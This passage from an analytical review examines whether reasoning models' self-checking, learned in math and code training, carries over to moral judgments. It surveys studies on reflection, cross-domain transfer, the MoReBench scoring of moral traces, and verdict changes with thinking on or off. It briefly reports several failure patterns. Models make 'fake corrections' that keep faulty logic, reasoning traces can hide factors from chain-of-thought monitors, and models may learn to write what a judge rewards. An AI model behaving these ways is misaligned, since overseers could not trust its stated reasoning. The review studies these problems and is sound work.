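The size of the effect is harder to judge. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every time would score roughly 0.62 on the pooled set. The reported 0.677 doesn't look much higher, though the comparison is rough because Arora and colleagues averaged over datasets instead of pooling them. The effect also varied across datasets, and declining to answer a dilemma is much simpler than weighing it.

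### What would count against the view

Researchers could measure the two pass rates in the odds calculation by collecting a model's own arguments for its moral verdicts and spoiling half of them. In each spoiled argument, they would replace the main reason with one that a panel of people with different moral outlooks agrees is poor, and keep the verdict, length and tone the same. The model would then re-read and check both kinds. If it passed 95% of the intact arguments and 90% of the spoiled ones, the justification view would be right about its checks. If it passed only 30% of the spoiled ones and still 95% of the intact ones, a passed check would raise 60% confidence to about 83%, and the view would be wrong about that model. Repeating the test on a version of the model from before its math and code training would show whether the training had made the checks better or worse.

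A poor result could simply mean that the model is bad at spotting weak arguments. To distinguish that from justification, the researchers could also include deliberately weakened arguments for the verdict the model rejects. Missing the weak reasons on both sides would indicate a general inability to spot them, while catching them only when they support the rejected verdict would indicate justification.

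The overconfidence claim needs a separate test that records the model's stated confidence before and after each re-reading. Its confidence might rise sharply after it checks a sum but hardly at all after it re-reads a moral argument. In that case, its moral checks could be as weak as claimed without making it overconfident, though they might still mislead readers.

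## Whether checking and backtracking correct errors at all

Both views assume that a reasoning model's checks correct some errors in mathematics, where it learned to check its work. If "wait, let me check" hardly ever leads to a wrong answer being fixed even there, training with a checker has taught the model little skill at evaluation that could carry over to moral questions.

### Answers that rarely change

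In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight open models on five sets of math problems, from the fairly easy MATH500 to the AIME competition. Some of the models had gone through reinforcement learning, and others had learned by imitating a stronger model's traces. They collected 3,427 traces from each model.

A reasoning model often states an answer, keeps reasoning and then states an answer again, sometimes several times. To find these candidate answers, Kang and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, go through each reasoning trace and mark every line that answered the question, rightly or wrongly. Human annotators checked 426 of the marked answers and agreed with the marking in about 94% of cases. A program then graded each candidate.

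Everything after the first candidate answer counts as reflection. A reflection is corrective when it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and confirmatory when it repeats a right answer or the same wrong one. It can also change a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and usually fewer than 2% were corrective. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

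### How many errors there were to correct

Even a model that checked its work perfectly could have a corrective share of only 2%. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right with its first answer, then rechecks every problem five times, stating an answer each time, for a total of 500 reflections. If it fixes each of its ten mistakes at the first recheck, ten reflections (2%) are corrective and the other 490 confirm a right answer.

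Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong first answers that the eight models corrected. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 89.1% of the time at its first answer and 90.6% at the end, so reflection gained 1.5 points out of a possible 10.9, or about 14%. Across the eight models, the gain ranges from 7% to 19% of the wrong first answers. Each model corrected at least that share, because the gain is what remains after subtracting the right answers that reflection spoiled.

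The averages hide a large difference between easy and hard problems:

| Model | Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers recovered (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH500 | 90.9% | 93.9% | 33% |
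| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 74.5% | 77.0% | 10% |

The MATH500 figures may be too high. So few first answers were wrong that a few mistakes in identifying candidate answers can change the figures a lot. If gpt-oss-120b mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the real answer further down would look like a correction.

The AIME figures could also understate how often models notice their errors, since a model may notice that its answer is wrong and still be unable to solve the problem. But it should then at least change its answer, and Kang and colleagues report that every model mostly confirmed its earlier answers on every set of problems. One of the smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got only a third of AIME 2025 right at its first answer, so much of what it confirmed there was presumably wrong.

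Kang and colleagues trained two small models and measured how often a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one. This happened only 4% to 6% of the time. They varied the share of training problems whose traces contained a correction, from none to all, and the rate barely changed.

### Checks made before the first answer

The study also starts counting reflections only after the first candidate answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 7,200 tokens on average before that answer and about 3,100 after it. If a model drops a minus sign early on, goes back and fixes it a few lines later, and then reaches a correct first candidate, the study counts this as a correct first try, even though the model checked its work and backtracked.

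Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Better first answers raised the smaller model's accuracy by 7.7 points and the larger model's by 4.6, while later reflection added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They conclude that the training mainly improves the first attempt. The models may have made fewer mistakes, or caught more of them before committing to an answer, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations.

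Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces with more reflection. They took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two conventional models on each set, using the same number of tokens. Training on six-answer traces raised accuracy by about 4 points more than training on one-answer traces, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

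Training on examples of rechecking made the models better at solving problems but hardly better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections expose a model to several routes to the same answer. If that is right, a checking habit can help a model learn, as it did in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, even if it corrects few errors when the model later uses it.

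### Errors that a model finds when told to look

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied corrections within the first solution and after it, testing two Qwen3 models and three distilled models on AIME 2025 and hard science questions. When the first solution was wrong, later solutions corrected it in only 1% to 8% of cases, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' results on hard problems.

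The researchers then inserted warnings about early errors into the traces of Qwen3-8B. During its first solution, the model corrected the error 67% of the time. In later solutions, it refused to correct the error 31% of the time, and 64% of the time it made what Jiang and colleagues call a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the faulty logic. The checks that Kang and colleagues left out of their count may therefore be the more effective ones. But the researchers pointed out these errors, so the model didn't have to find them itself.

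Prompting can also improve checks made after an answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that such checks in DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five wrong answers, all by correcting the format. In QwQ they fixed none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct, cut each trace off after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to work out why it had failed, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62. Since all 62 answers were wrong, the experiment can't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Asking a model why it failed may also reveal that its answer was wrong.

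*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, had to find the earliest wrong step in a piece of arithmetic or algebra with one planted error. It sometimes named exactly the right step. Models can evidently find more errors than their own checks turn up. This again raises doubt about whether models check their answers to moral questions without the right prompt, since people who ask for advice don't usually add that the model's first verdict is wrong.

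Newer models may need less help. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on the newer MiniMax-M2 and found relatively more self-monitoring in traces with right answers than in traces with wrong ones. The earlier models showed no such link. This is only a correlation, and MiniMax-M2 made so few mistakes that the comparison included just 118 wrong traces. Its reflection was still mostly monitoring, and it rarely identified why an attempt had failed.

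### Why a model keeps checking

If most rechecks only confirm an answer, something other than an error must trigger many of them. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads the question, and rechecks more when its working contradicts that guess. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 first guesses that "strawberry" contains two r's, then correctly works out that it contains three, but keeps rechecking the result.

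Dang and colleagues measured the guess by having three models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then compared these guesses with the answer the model gave after reasoning. On letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses disagreed more with the final answer.

A harder question might cause both a bad guess and a long trace, so the researchers also changed the guess itself. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on false statements about the answers to letter-counting questions it had guessed well. Its traces on those questions were about 455 tokens long, compared with 355 for a model trained on statements about other questions, and its accuracy was 83.4% rather than 89.5%. In the same kind of comparison, training on true statements about questions it had guessed badly shortened the traces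 from about 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. The early guess therefore affected how long the model reasoned and sometimes its final answer.

In a further experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached its first answer. The remaining text shrank by 31% to 54%. This is weaker evidence about the guess, because a model that can't see the question can't check its answer against it. But accuracy barely fell on the easy tasks and rose on the harder ones, so the lost rechecks can't have helped much.

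In mathematics, a model usually abandons its early guess after reasoning, even though the guess would be a verdict already reached on the justification view. By majority vote, DeepSeek-R1's early guesses were right on one of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its reasoned answers were right on 23. The working produced a definite number, which the model couldn't argue away to keep its guess.

Moral reasoning might turn out differently. Suppose the model's first inclination about the expense claim is to favor a private word with the colleague. An argument for reporting would contradict that inclination and prompt a "wait", while the model would accept an argument for the private word without examining it. Its checking would be real but one-sided. This is a conjecture, since all of Dang and colleagues' tasks had numerical or multiple-choice answers, and they acknowledge that a first guess isn't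 yet well defined for open-ended tasks.

### Answers that a model can't reach without its trace

The AIME scores also limit how much of a mathematical trace can be justification for an answer the model already had. QwQ-32B, for example, got none of the 30 AIME problems right when it guessed without a trace, and solved 22 with one. If a model can't reach an answer without writing a trace, it didn't have the answer when it started writing, so the trace must carry at least part of the computation that produces it.

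The argument from necessity applies to the trace as a whole, though, and doesn't show that any particular "wait" was needed. Chen and colleagues took ten questions that DeepSeek-R1 or a similar model had answered, replaced individual steps with incompatible ones and let the model continue. The steps' estimated necessity averaged only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a model may need the working that leads to an answer but few of the rechecks that follow it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trace the argument to a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, they find that even a necessary trace can leave out a factor that strongly influenced the answer.

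The argument from necessity doesn't apply to the expense claim, because a model can recommend a private conversation without writing out any reasoning. A model may still use the reasoning it does write, but this argument can't establish that.

### An open-ended task with rules

Moral questions rarely have a single answer to check against, so results from an open-ended task are more relevant to them. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of short trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

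A valid trick question needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, must be clear and fairly simple, and can't copy a published item from the test. In half of the sessions the models had to invent four questions, and in the other half they had to find four existing ones from outside the test. Three language models judged each question, and one "fail" was enough to reject it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

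The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed and asked it to explain why and write advice for itself. Each model then tried again with that advice. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

The score could not fall, because valid questions kept their pass and the models replaced only the failed ones. The gain of 21 points means only that about 27% of the replacements passed, compared with 23% of the original questions. On these figures, reflecting on a failure was little better than trying again. The failures may have come mainly from sessions that were going badly, in which case reflection helped somewhat more than this suggests. Weatherhead and colleagues also had the models replace failed questions without any advice, and this worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice they tried.

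The two halves of the experiment differed, however. Replacements passed less often than first attempts when the models had to invent questions (about 13% versus 17%), but more often when they had to find existing ones (about 44% versus 29%). Reflection seems to have helped more when the models had existing material to draw on, which fits the modest version of the hopeful view.

When a replacement failed, it failed in the same way as before in 484 of 567 cases, or 85%. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a repeat in about 75% of cases, so the excess is real but only about 11 points. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it wasn't part of the test. After the failure, it defended the choice and submitted the same riddle again.

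Models sold as reasoning models showed no advantage over the others from their extra training in reasoning. The paper's main comparison gives them a smaller gain, 0.036 against 0.111, but its pass rates for individual models put the average gain at about 0.22 for both groups.

None of the trick questions required a model to weigh one consideration against another, so the experiment doesn't test the strong version of the hopeful view. It better tests the modest version, which relies on rules that an answer can clearly break. Weatherhead and colleagues' models had the information that their question had failed, and they tried to explain why before trying again. A model giving moral advice would usually have to detect the broken rule by itself.

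## Whether gains from mathematics and code reach open-ended and moral questions

If training on mathematics teaches a model to evaluate its own work in general, the model should also get better at tasks outside mathematics. Researchers can test this by training a model on math alone and comparing its scores on other tasks before and after. These scores are only indirect evidence, because a model can improve for reasons unrelated to checking its work, and it can check more without improving.

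### Training on math and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 openly released reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in math had not improved much at other tasks. Because those models differ in size, training data and much else, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math examples in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The other was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only the solutions whose final answer was right.

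Both methods raised its math scores a great deal, from an average of 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and 49.8% with imitation of long reasoning traces. Outside math, the results were very different:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
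| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement learning on math improved all eight scores, but by very uneven amounts. About two thirds of the total gain on the first four tests comes from ACPBench, where imitation helped just as much. A model that jumps from 10.7% to over 65% whichever way it is trained may mostly have learned to answer in the form the test expects. (The paper prints 60.0% as the average of the reinforcement learning scores on these four tests, but they average 51.0%.)

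Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in math. Relative gains make low starting scores count heavily, since going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 100%. For the last four tests in the table, the index after reinforcement learning is 29.3%, but it would be about 5% without CoQA. Instruction following, probably the closest of the eight to giving advice, improved by less than one point.

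### Keeping old abilities and gaining new habits

Huan and colleagues first credited the difference to reinforcement learning. In the 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they instead credit on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it wrote itself. They report that on-policy training matters whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

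Learning to imitate another model's solutions makes a model more likely to produce text it would seldom have written, and this can change how it writes about everything. A model that learns from its own attempts only makes some of its existing ways of answering more common and others rarer. The measurements from 2025 fit this account. After reinforcement learning, KL divergence, which measures how far a model's word probabilities have moved, was 0.084 on math problems and 0.019 on instruction-following prompts. After imitation of the larger model's shorter solutions, it was 0.372 and 0.283, respectively.

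*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* disputes a sharp contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning. During supervised training on long reasoning traces, performance in other subjects fell at first, then recovered and improved, so an experiment that stops early can make supervised training look worse than it is. Results also depended on data quality and the starting model's ability.

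For moral questions, the on-policy explanation is less encouraging than the scores. If reinforcement learning on math preserves a model's other abilities because it hardly changes how the model writes outside math, it is also unlikely to have given the model a new habit there. An average of 0.019 could still hide a few important changes, since a single "but" can reverse an argument. However, it does not suggest that the model's writing changed in general.

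In one example, Huan and colleagues asked the trained models to write an email telling a boss that the sender was quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. For each model, they listed the words that the original model would have ranked differently. The list for the imitating model had 158 entries, including "Wait" several times and "check" twice. The list for the model trained by reinforcement learning had 14, including "formally". The vocabulary of checking carried over from math to an email in the imitating model, which had become much worse at following instructions. One prompt can't show how common this pattern is, but this result is another reason not to treat "wait" as a sign of better judgment.

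### Where the gains run out

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, are more pessimistic about transfer. They compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they had started from, on 16 benchmarks covering math, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact verification. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points on other kinds. Results varied a lot between models. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, trained only on math, gained 5.1 points in math and 1.7 elsewhere, while a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.12 points in its own domain and lost 23.31 outside it.

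The researchers then trained one small model three times, each time on 40,000 problems of a single type: math, code, or knowledge-intensive questions from other subjects. Math training helped with code and code training helped with math, but neither helped reliably with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Math and code have definite steps and precise rules, whereas a legal or financial question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. By that account, the expense claim is much more like a legal question than a number puzzle, so transfer looks unlikely.

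However, gains on legal and medical tests depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. A model can check a diagnosis as carefully as a sum and still get it wrong because it doesn't know what a drug does. Similarly, Huan and colleagues' model gained 15 points in science but under 3 in medicine. In the expense claim, the question supplies most of what the model needs, so missing knowledge matters less, and the tests may understate how much a habit of checking could help there.

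Hu and colleagues' small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it presumably wrote "wait" and rechecked its work before the experiment began. The experiment measures only what further math practice adds. If the earlier habits already helped the model with legal questions, that benefit would be in its starting score, and the measured gain could be very small even if the habits had carried over completely. However, the researchers repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a conventional model without that preparation, and report that their conclusions held.

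Transfer was better in the opposite direction, since training on the knowledge-intensive questions did improve performance on math and code. A general habit of careful reasoning should help in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests that the model is learning something more specific, or that math and code have more room for improvement.

### Open-ended requests

The tests described so far all have answer keys. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested how training on math affects answers to open-ended requests, which people or models have to judge. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts in every run, and varied only the type of prompt and the type of reward. One run used competition math with a checker, and another used ordinary chat prompts with a reward model.

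The main open-ended test, Arena-Hard, has 500 prompts. A judge model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.5% at the start, 64.2% after training on math, and 79.4% after training on chat.

Some of the rise from 26.5% to 64.2% could come from learning to give one complete answer. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, trained to continue text and not yet prepared for use as an assistant. It may be able to respond to a request but still ramble, repeat itself or fail to stop. This possibility weakens what at first looks like the best evidence yet that training with a checker helps on tasks whose answers can't be checked.

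On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after math training. If every response that hit the limit lost its comparison, the base model won about 36% of the rest (26.5 divided by 0.744). Learning to finish within the limit would then account for about 9 of the 38 points gained. This rough estimate leaves out responses that finished in time but were badly organized, so learning to answer properly could account for more.

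The results for other starting models suggest that it does:

| Starting model | Arena-Hard before | After math with a checker | After chat with a reward model | MATH500 before and after math training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% | 71.6% to 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.6% | 69.0% | 85.1% | 68.4% to 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.0% | 27.2% | 45.9% | 43.6% to 46.8% |

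Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to answer requests before math training, which added only 1.2 points to its Arena-Hard score. It also learned less math than Qwen3-4B-Base, so there was less to carry over. But if Arena-Hard gains were proportional to math gains, its smaller improvement on MATH500 would still have added about 15 points. The gains weren't proportional across the two Qwen models either, since the larger one gained more in math and less on Arena-Hard.

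The timing of the gains also fits this explanation. After one pass through the math problems, Qwen3-4B-Base had made about half of its eventual gain on MATH500, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a second open-ended test, was only 3.0%, slightly lower than before training. That score rose to 27.2% by the fifth pass, but only to 29.9% by the fifteenth. On a set of programming problems posed as user requests, the model's score rose from 7.3% to 81.1% between the first and fifth passes. Yin and colleagues attribute the very low early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format, and the open-ended scores could well have risen for the same reason.

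One result complicates this explanation. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 recorded conversations lowered its Arena-Hard score to 12.6%, so practice with the form of a conversation isn't enough. But the same training also cut its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 46.2%, which looks more like the general damage that Huan and colleagues found after imitation. Most of the first rise probably still comes from a base model learning to use abilities it already had. One could test this by training the base model on its own chat responses until it answered requests well, and only then training it on math.

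Yin and colleagues also found that the checker made little difference to what the model learned from math. When the reward model scored responses to the same math problems, the trained model scored 65.8% on Arena-Hard, nearly the same as with the checker. Training on chat raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%, almost as much as training on math did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The checker had a clearer advantage on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%). If a reward model working without a reference answer produces nearly the same improvement in math, that improvement is unlikely to come from a habit that only training with a checker can produce.

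These experiments were small, though, and the models answered without a separate reasoning stage. Their MATH500 responses were about as long after training as before. The open-ended gains therefore didn't come from the long traces full of "wait" that reasoning models write, and the study can't show how a model with those habits would do on an open-ended task. The scores also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the math-trained model scored 32.8% on Arena-Hard and the chat-trained model 40.5%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but the gap was half as large.

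### Scoring moral reasoning

A judge that picks the better of two responses may prefer the verdict it agrees with. *MoReBench* (2025) uses a more detailed standard, with 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. In some scenarios, the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care. In others, the model is an agent that has to decide for itself, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

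Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, with weights from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A second expert reviewed each list. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the reasoning trace and decides which criteria it meets. As the researchers describe it, the score amounts to:

> score = 100 × (weight of good points included + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

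All weights count as positive numbers here. (The printed equation codes each criterion as 1 or −1, which doesn't produce the 0-to-100 scale described in the text, so this version follows the description.)

For the expense claim, an invented and much shorter list might give 3 points for noting that the claim is unfair to the employer, 2 for considering how a report would affect the colleague, 2 for explaining why one of these outweighs the other, and 1 for proposing a concrete next step. Advising the worker to help hide the false claim would have a weight of −3. A trace that mentions both considerations, suggests a private word and doesn't recommend a cover-up gets 9 of the 11 points, or 82 out of 100, without explaining why kindness to the colleague should outweigh fairness to the employer.

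That trace would also score 82 if the model had settled on the private word before writing anything. A trace earns credit for covering what matters, and the five categories of criteria (identifying considerations, clear process, logical process, helpful outcome and harmless outcome) don't include revising a verdict. Identifying considerations is the largest category, with 38.6% of the criteria. A model that raises an objection only to dismiss it can get the same credit for identifying it as a model that changes its verdict.

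The researchers' own test of MoReBench's scoring shows that it depends little on where the verdict came from. They gave experts 30 dilemmas, each with a randomly assigned conclusion, and asked for traces of low, medium and high quality that supported it. Other experts wrote high-quality traces for the opposite conclusions. Better traces scored higher, and the high-quality traces for opposite conclusions scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria don't seem to favor one side. But because the writers had to defend a conclusion they had been given, even the best of these traces are justification rather than evaluation, however carefully they treat the opposing reasons. A high score on MoReBench can therefore reflect either one.

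### What the correlations can show

The researchers scored 14 reasoning models from 2025 on half the scenarios and compared the results with the models' scores on four other benchmarks: AIME 2025 for math, LiveCodeBench for code, Humanity's Last Exam for general reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which measures what users prefer. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. Models that were better at math or code were not noticeably better at moral reasoning. Similarly, the reasoning models in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment had no clear advantage at writing trick questions.

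With only 14 models, these correlations are very imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.67. The models also come from only six families, and models in the same family tend to have similar scores, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent models would.

Even a precisely estimated correlation near zero wouldn't show that math training has no effect on moral reasoning, because the correlations compare finished models, not one model before and after math training. All 14 models had extensive training in reasoning. If that training had added 10 points to every model's moral score, the scores would still differ because of the models' other training, and their correlation with math scores could still be zero.

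The 14 traces aren't equally complete either. For openly released models, gpt-oss-120b was given the full reasoning trace, but for the eight closed models it was usually given a generated summary. A summary can leave out a consideration that received serious attention in the full trace. Gemini-2.5-Pro met only 26.9% of the criteria for logical process, which cover how a trace weighs and connects considerations, while the openly released Qwen3-235B met 65.1%. Some of that difference may come from the summaries.

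Longer traces also have an advantage, because they have more chances to mention something on the list. In three of the model families, the smallest model scored highest, and the researchers suggest that small models write out more of their reasoning while large ones do more of it implicitly. To adjust for length, they also report a version that multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. On this version, the largest model usually scores higher than the smaller ones in its family. Neither version shows a clear relationship with math or code, but the ranking changes so much with the adjustment for length that it is a poor guide to which model reasons best.

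The researchers emphasize logical process, concluding that recent gains in logical reasoning in math and code "have not fully generalized" to moral situations. Their text gives an average of 41.5% for this category, but their results table gives 47.9%, which matches the average of its 14 rows. The other four averages in the text are also lower than those in the table. Logical process scores lowest in both, but in the table it is only about 2 points below helpful outcomes. Its criteria may be harder to meet than the others, and the researchers don't report how the same models did on them before they were trained on math and code.

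The judge also adds some uncertainty. The researchers compared its decisions with those of human experts on several groups of responses. Its lowest score for any group was about 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and wrongly credited criteria. The experts agreed with each other well but not perfectly.

### A method that transfers and a habit that transfers

Models that score low on MoReBench can improve with training. Zhang and colleagues, whose small judge model marks responses to moral dilemmas, used MoReBench criteria as the reward for reinforcement learning. They tried several algorithms common in mathematical training. The most successful, DAPO, raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 0.37 to 0.67, while GRPO raised it to 0.54. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, rose from 0.44 to 0.69 with DAPO, so these gains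 can't all come from a base model learning to answer.

The scores can't be compared directly with those in *MoReBench*, because the formula is different:

> reward = share of good points included − share of bad points included

Each share is weighted. In the invented list for the expense claim, the trace that scored 82 under the first formula would get 6/8 − 0, or 0.75, under the second. A trace that said nothing relevant would get 27 under the first formula, because it didn't recommend a cover-up, but 0 under the second.

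Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard RLVR methods can "effectively transfer to moral reasoning". Their evidence is that an algorithm developed for math also works on moral questions when a list of criteria replaces the answer key. They did not test whether habits transfer, which would mean that a model trained on math reasons differently about moral questions it was never trained on. They trained their models directly on moral scenarios, and their comparison contains no model trained only on math.

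If anything, the method's success makes it harder to detect whether the habit has transferred in finished models. If a company has trained its model with criteria like these, the model may carefully survey both sides of the expense claim for reasons unrelated to its math training.

It is also unclear whether the trained models weigh considerations better. Zhang and colleagues describe using the same small judge to supply rewards and to evaluate responses, so part of the gain may come from learning to write what that judge scores highly. They also mapped the high-scoring responses to a few problems by meaning and found that responses to the moral problems clustered more tightly than responses to the mathematical ones. This is surprising because the moral dilemmas are supposed to allow several defensible answers. One possible reason is that the surest way to satisfy 20 or more criteria is to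 write much the same thorough survey every time, whatever the verdict.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises a related worry about preference training. Human raters and reward models tend to favor responses that mention human rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so a model can learn to use this language in dilemmas whether or not the principles guide its decisions. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by An and Du, in which reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning improved generalization beyond the training data. Such generalization would be more useful than a higher score on familiar scenarios, but it came from moral training, so the study doesn't show how math training affects moral reasoning.

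The missing experiment would train three copies of one model that already answers requests well. The first would be trained on math with a checker, the second on moral scenarios with criteria, and the third on math and then on moral scenarios. If the math-only copy did better on new dilemmas than the original model, some of what it learned from math would have transferred. If it didn't, but the third copy learned from the moral scenarios faster than the second, math training would at least have made moral reasoning easier to learn, like the head start that Kim and colleagues' models had with political claims.

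Scores alone wouldn't show whether checking was what carried over. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues studied how a 7-billion-parameter model whose later training used only logic puzzles transferred to math. They used a classifier to sort each stretch of the model's reasoning traces into one of nine types, then followed recurring sequences of steps through training. The same approach would work on the math-only copy's answers to dilemmas. It could show, for example, whether objections to the first verdict became more common after math training, and whether they came before or only after the model committed itself. To find out whether an objection affected the verdict, researchers would still have to change the facts behind it and see whether the verdict changed.

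## Whether longer reasoning changes moral verdicts

In mathematics, reasoning often changes a model's answer. QwQ-32B, for example, used it to solve AIME problems whose answers it couldn't guess. If models evaluate moral questions in a similar way, reasoning should replace some of their first verdicts with better ones. Many models let users turn thinking on and off, so researchers can compare quick and reasoned verdicts from the same model.

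### How many verdicts flip

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with thinking off and on. The scenarios ranged from trolley problems to policy dilemmas such as predictive policing. Each model had to give one of two verdicts, pick the ethical framework it had used from six options, and explain itself in two or three sentences. Madur asked every question three times in each mode and compared the majority answers.

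| Model | Average reasoning tokens per call | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

"Thinking" meant very different things for these models. Claude's 33 tokens are a sentence or two, which leaves little room to raise an objection and answer it. But Gemini wrote 16 times as much and changed its verdict just as rarely. (Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal reasoning, so its two modes differed less than the others'.)

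Some of the changes are probably due to chance. The three verdicts within a single mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model is evenly split on a scenario, two majority votes will differ half the time, so seven such scenarios would produce three or four changes even if reasoning had no effect. The framework labels varied within a mode on 4 to 22 scenarios, so chance could also explain many of the changes in that column.

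Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label on a model's rationale more often than it changes the verdict. This is expected under the justification view, since a model defending a fixed verdict can still change its reasons. However, the label could also change more often because it has six options while the verdict has two, and because different ethical frameworks often support the same verdict.

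Most of the flips were on scenarios where the models already disagreed. With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, and at least one dissented on the other 21. Madur's figures imply 25 flips in total, only four of them on the agreed scenarios. The models therefore changed about 1% of their verdicts on the agreed scenarios and about 20% on the disputed ones, which included pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, and editing the genes of embryos. Part of this difference may also be chance, because a model that is unsure about a scenario is more likely both to dissent and to flip.

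### Two readings of a low flip rate

A model that only justifies its first verdict will rarely flip, because nothing it writes can change its mind. A model that evaluates well will also rarely flip if its first verdicts are mostly sound. With two possible verdicts, the flip rate combines two kinds of change:

> flip rate = (share of first verdicts that are unsound × chance of correcting one) + (share that are sound × chance of spoiling one)

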